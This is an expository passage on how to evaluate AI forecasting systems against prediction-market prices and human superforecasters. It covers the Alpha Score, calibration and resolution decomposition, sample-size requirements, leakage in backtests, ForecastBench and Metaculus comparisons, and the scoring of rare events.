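Beating the base rate takes only a little knowledge. The price of a Polymarket contract is a much harder baseline, since it reflects what many traders know about the particular question. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, describe a benchmark built on this comparison. AI agents commit to their forecasts in encoded form before a deadline and reveal them afterwards, so no agent can copy another or change its answer. The benchmark records the market price at the deadline and computes

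Alpha Score = market's Brier score − agent's Brier score

If the price is 0.60 and the agent forecasts 0.80, the agent's score for that question is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12 if the event happens and 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28 if it doesn't. An agent that repeats the price always scores 0.

On shared questions this score cannot change anyone's rank, as *Beyond Brier* points out, because the market's error on a question is the same for every agent. What it adds is a meaningful zero. It also leads to a useful split. Agent and market face the same outcomes, so their uncertainty terms are equal and cancel when we subtract one decomposition from the other:

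Alpha Score = (agent's resolution − market's resolution) + (market's miscalibration − agent's miscalibration)

The first bracket is the resolution gain and the second is the calibration gap. With bins, the equation holds only approximately. An agent can beat the market by sorting events better, by stating better probabilities, or both. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov illustrate this with a simulation of 350 forecasts per agent. One agent beat the market by about 0.005 through higher resolution, despite worse calibration. Another beat it by 0.003 almost entirely through better calibration. The simulated agents are named after real models, but the results are not evidence about those models.

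Such a diagnosis also requires more than 350 forecasts, because splitting the score into its components takes far more questions than estimating the total. With ten bins, a perfectly calibrated agent would have a miscalibration term of about 0.005 by chance, and the simulated agents' terms ranged from 0.005 to 0.012.

The total score needs many too. For a question with price *b*, forecast *p* and true probability *q*, the agent's score is *b*² − *p*² − 2*Y*(*b* − *p*). Only *Y* is random, so the variance is

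4*q*(1 − *q*)(*b* − *p*)²

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov take *q* = 0.5 and a typical disagreement of 0.15 between agent and market. For a one-sided test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power, they get

*n* ≈ 0.139 / (true edge)²

which is about 350 questions for an edge of 0.02 and 1,400 for an edge of 0.01. A two-sided test would need 441 for an edge of 0.02. They assume independent markets and suggest resampling in blocks when several concern the same election.

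An edge of 0.02 is very optimistic, though. The expected score on a question is (*b* − *q*)² − (*p* − *q*)², so an agent that disagrees with the price by 0.15 and is exactly right gains 0.0225. To gain 0.02, it would have to be almost exactly right whenever it disagreed. An agent that disagrees by 0.05 and is always exactly right gains only 0.0025, and proving that edge would take about 2,500 questions. Larger disagreements make the score noisier, but the possible gain grows faster than the noise.

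### Replaying resolved markets

Waiting for thousands of new outcomes takes years, so researchers also test models on questions that have already resolved. But the model's training data may contain the answers, or its searches may return articles written after the event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) therefore treats questions about events that have not yet happened as the ideal test.

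Hindcast closes the second leak. Ye and colleagues built a fixed archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments and set a cut-off date for each market, earlier than the date it closed. When a model searches the archive, the software returns only posts from before the cut-off. Avoiding the first leak still depends on the choice of model, so they tested nine open models that predate the test period. Eight of the nine had a lower Brier score with the archive than without it. The largest relative reduction was 23 percent, for Qwen3-32B, whose score fell from 0.234 to 0.179.

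Search helped most with sports, awards and commodity prices, and hurt with entertainment. Most of the entertainment questions asked whether a song would reach number one that week, and nearly all resolved no. The models stayed near that base rate without search, but when they searched, they found enthusiastic fans and became too confident that the song would reach number one.

These scores are hard to generalise because of how the markets were selected. In the original pool, 83 percent of the markets with a yes-or-no result resolved no, so a constant forecast of 17 percent would score 0.14. Ye and colleagues balanced their test set of 216 markets between yes and no outcomes, and the best constant forecast on it scores 0.25. If they had selected only by outcome, about half of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gave 17 percent would happen in the balanced set, and the forecaster would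 look badly miscalibrated because of the selection alone.

They also used the answers to select questions in another way. A language model judged how strongly the earlier Reddit posts supported the outcome that later occurred, and they kept only the markets with strong support. This removed many markets where the evidence pointed the wrong way, so search probably looks more useful on the 216 markets than it would on new ones. A replay meant to measure calibration should select questions using only information from before the cut-off.

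### Live comparisons of AI and human forecasters

ForecastBench avoids leaks by using only questions about future events. A new set of 500 questions comes out every two weeks, half from prediction platforms and half from data series such as share prices or inflation. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. For the leading system, from Cassi AI, the p-value for a difference was 0.41.

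The two sides did not answer the same questions. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and the AI systems have been answering newer questions since. ForecastBench bridges the gap with a difficulty adjustment, which Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe:

- **Market questions.** The difficulty of a question is the squared error of the market price, which the benchmark subtracts from the forecaster's squared error.
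- **Data questions.** There is no price, so a statistical model treats each score as the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect and estimates both together. Systems that answered both older and newer questions link the two sets.

The second method becomes less reliable as the chain of comparisons between two forecasters gets longer. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters, for example, answered no questions in common, so they could be compared only through other models.

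The adjusted market score is the Alpha Score with its sign reversed, so forecasting the market price scores zero. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) used it to test 527 entries against the price on the day forecasts were due. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system beat the price by 0.022, and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017. Each result would be significant on its own, and other people had singled out these two before the analysis. However, the superforecasters' figure is based on only 57 resolved questions.

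The 442 entries were at a disadvantage because the market price in their prompts was ten days older than the one in the test, and its Brier score was about 0.008 worse. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than they would have by copying the older price. Some do copy it; Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. An audit that supplies a price should therefore report the score for repeating that price.

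ForecastBench publishes its results as a Brier Index, (1 − √Brier score) × 100, on which always answering 50 percent scores 50. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, at first called the index strictly proper. The Forecasting Research Institute later acknowledged the mistake, because on a single question the index reduces to the absolute error, which rewards exaggeration. This does not affect the ranking. But index values from different dates are not comparable, because the benchmark adds back the average difficulty of all its market questions before taking the square root. Dominus shows that the superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although their forecasts and adjusted score had not changed.

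Metaculus has the cleaner design because its professional forecasters and bots answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. In spring 2026, the team of the ten best bots scored 1.25 points below the professionals on 99 questions, with a 95 percent interval from −4.87 to 2.37. A year earlier, it had been 20 points behind. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points in the newest round (p = 0.935).

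These results rule out a large human lead but can't show that the teams are equal. The spring interval implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question, so 99 independent questions could reliably detect only a gap of about 5 points. Detecting a true gap of 1.25 points would take about 1,650 questions. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. That may well be true, and de Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places in the open Metaculus Cup in August. But in Wilson's data, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would allow a more direct comparison.

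The headline results of these comparisons don't separate calibration from resolution. Epoch AI, which republishes ForecastBench's results, lists an overall score and separate scores for data and market questions. Metaculus's head-to-head score also combines both qualities. But ForecastBench publishes the forecasts, so an auditor could compute a miscalibration term for the AI systems, some of which have thousands of resolved market questions. The superforecasters have only 57, which is too few because, with ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could get an ECE of up to about 0.09 by chance.

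### Rare events

About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1, according to Dominus. Near 0 and 1, the Brier score hardly distinguishes forecasts that imply very different actions. For an insurer facing a loss of $1 million, a 1 percent risk costs $10,000 on average and a 0.1 percent risk costs $1,000. But if the true probability is 1 percent, forecasting 0.1 percent instead raises the expected Brier score by only 0.009², or 0.00008, while it raises the expected log score by 0.014.

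The table shows what each forecast would score on 100 such questions, depending on how many of the events happen.

| Events | Brier, 1% | Brier, 0.1% | Log score, 1% | Log score, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0000 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 | 0.056 | 0.070 |
| 2 | 0.0197 | 0.0200 | 0.102 | 0.139 |

If the true probability is 1 percent, there is a 37 percent chance that none of the 100 events happens. Both scores then favour the forecaster who understated the risk by a factor of ten, so switching to the log score doesn't solve the problem of a small sample. But the log score needs fewer questions. By a normal approximation, telling the two forecasts apart with 80 percent power would take about 2,100 independent questions with the log score and 3,800 with the Brier score. If the auditor clips forecasts at 1 percent, however, the two forecasts become identical.

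Calibration at these probabilities is just as hard to check. If none of 300 independent events happens, the auditor can rule out an average risk above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. Ruling out an average risk above 0.1 percent takes 3,000 events, none of which happens. No forecaster will have that many outcomes for a risk such as a nuclear accident, so the auditor has to rely on more frequent events that might lead to an accident, such as failures of a reactor's cooling system, and on an argument that connects those events to accidents.
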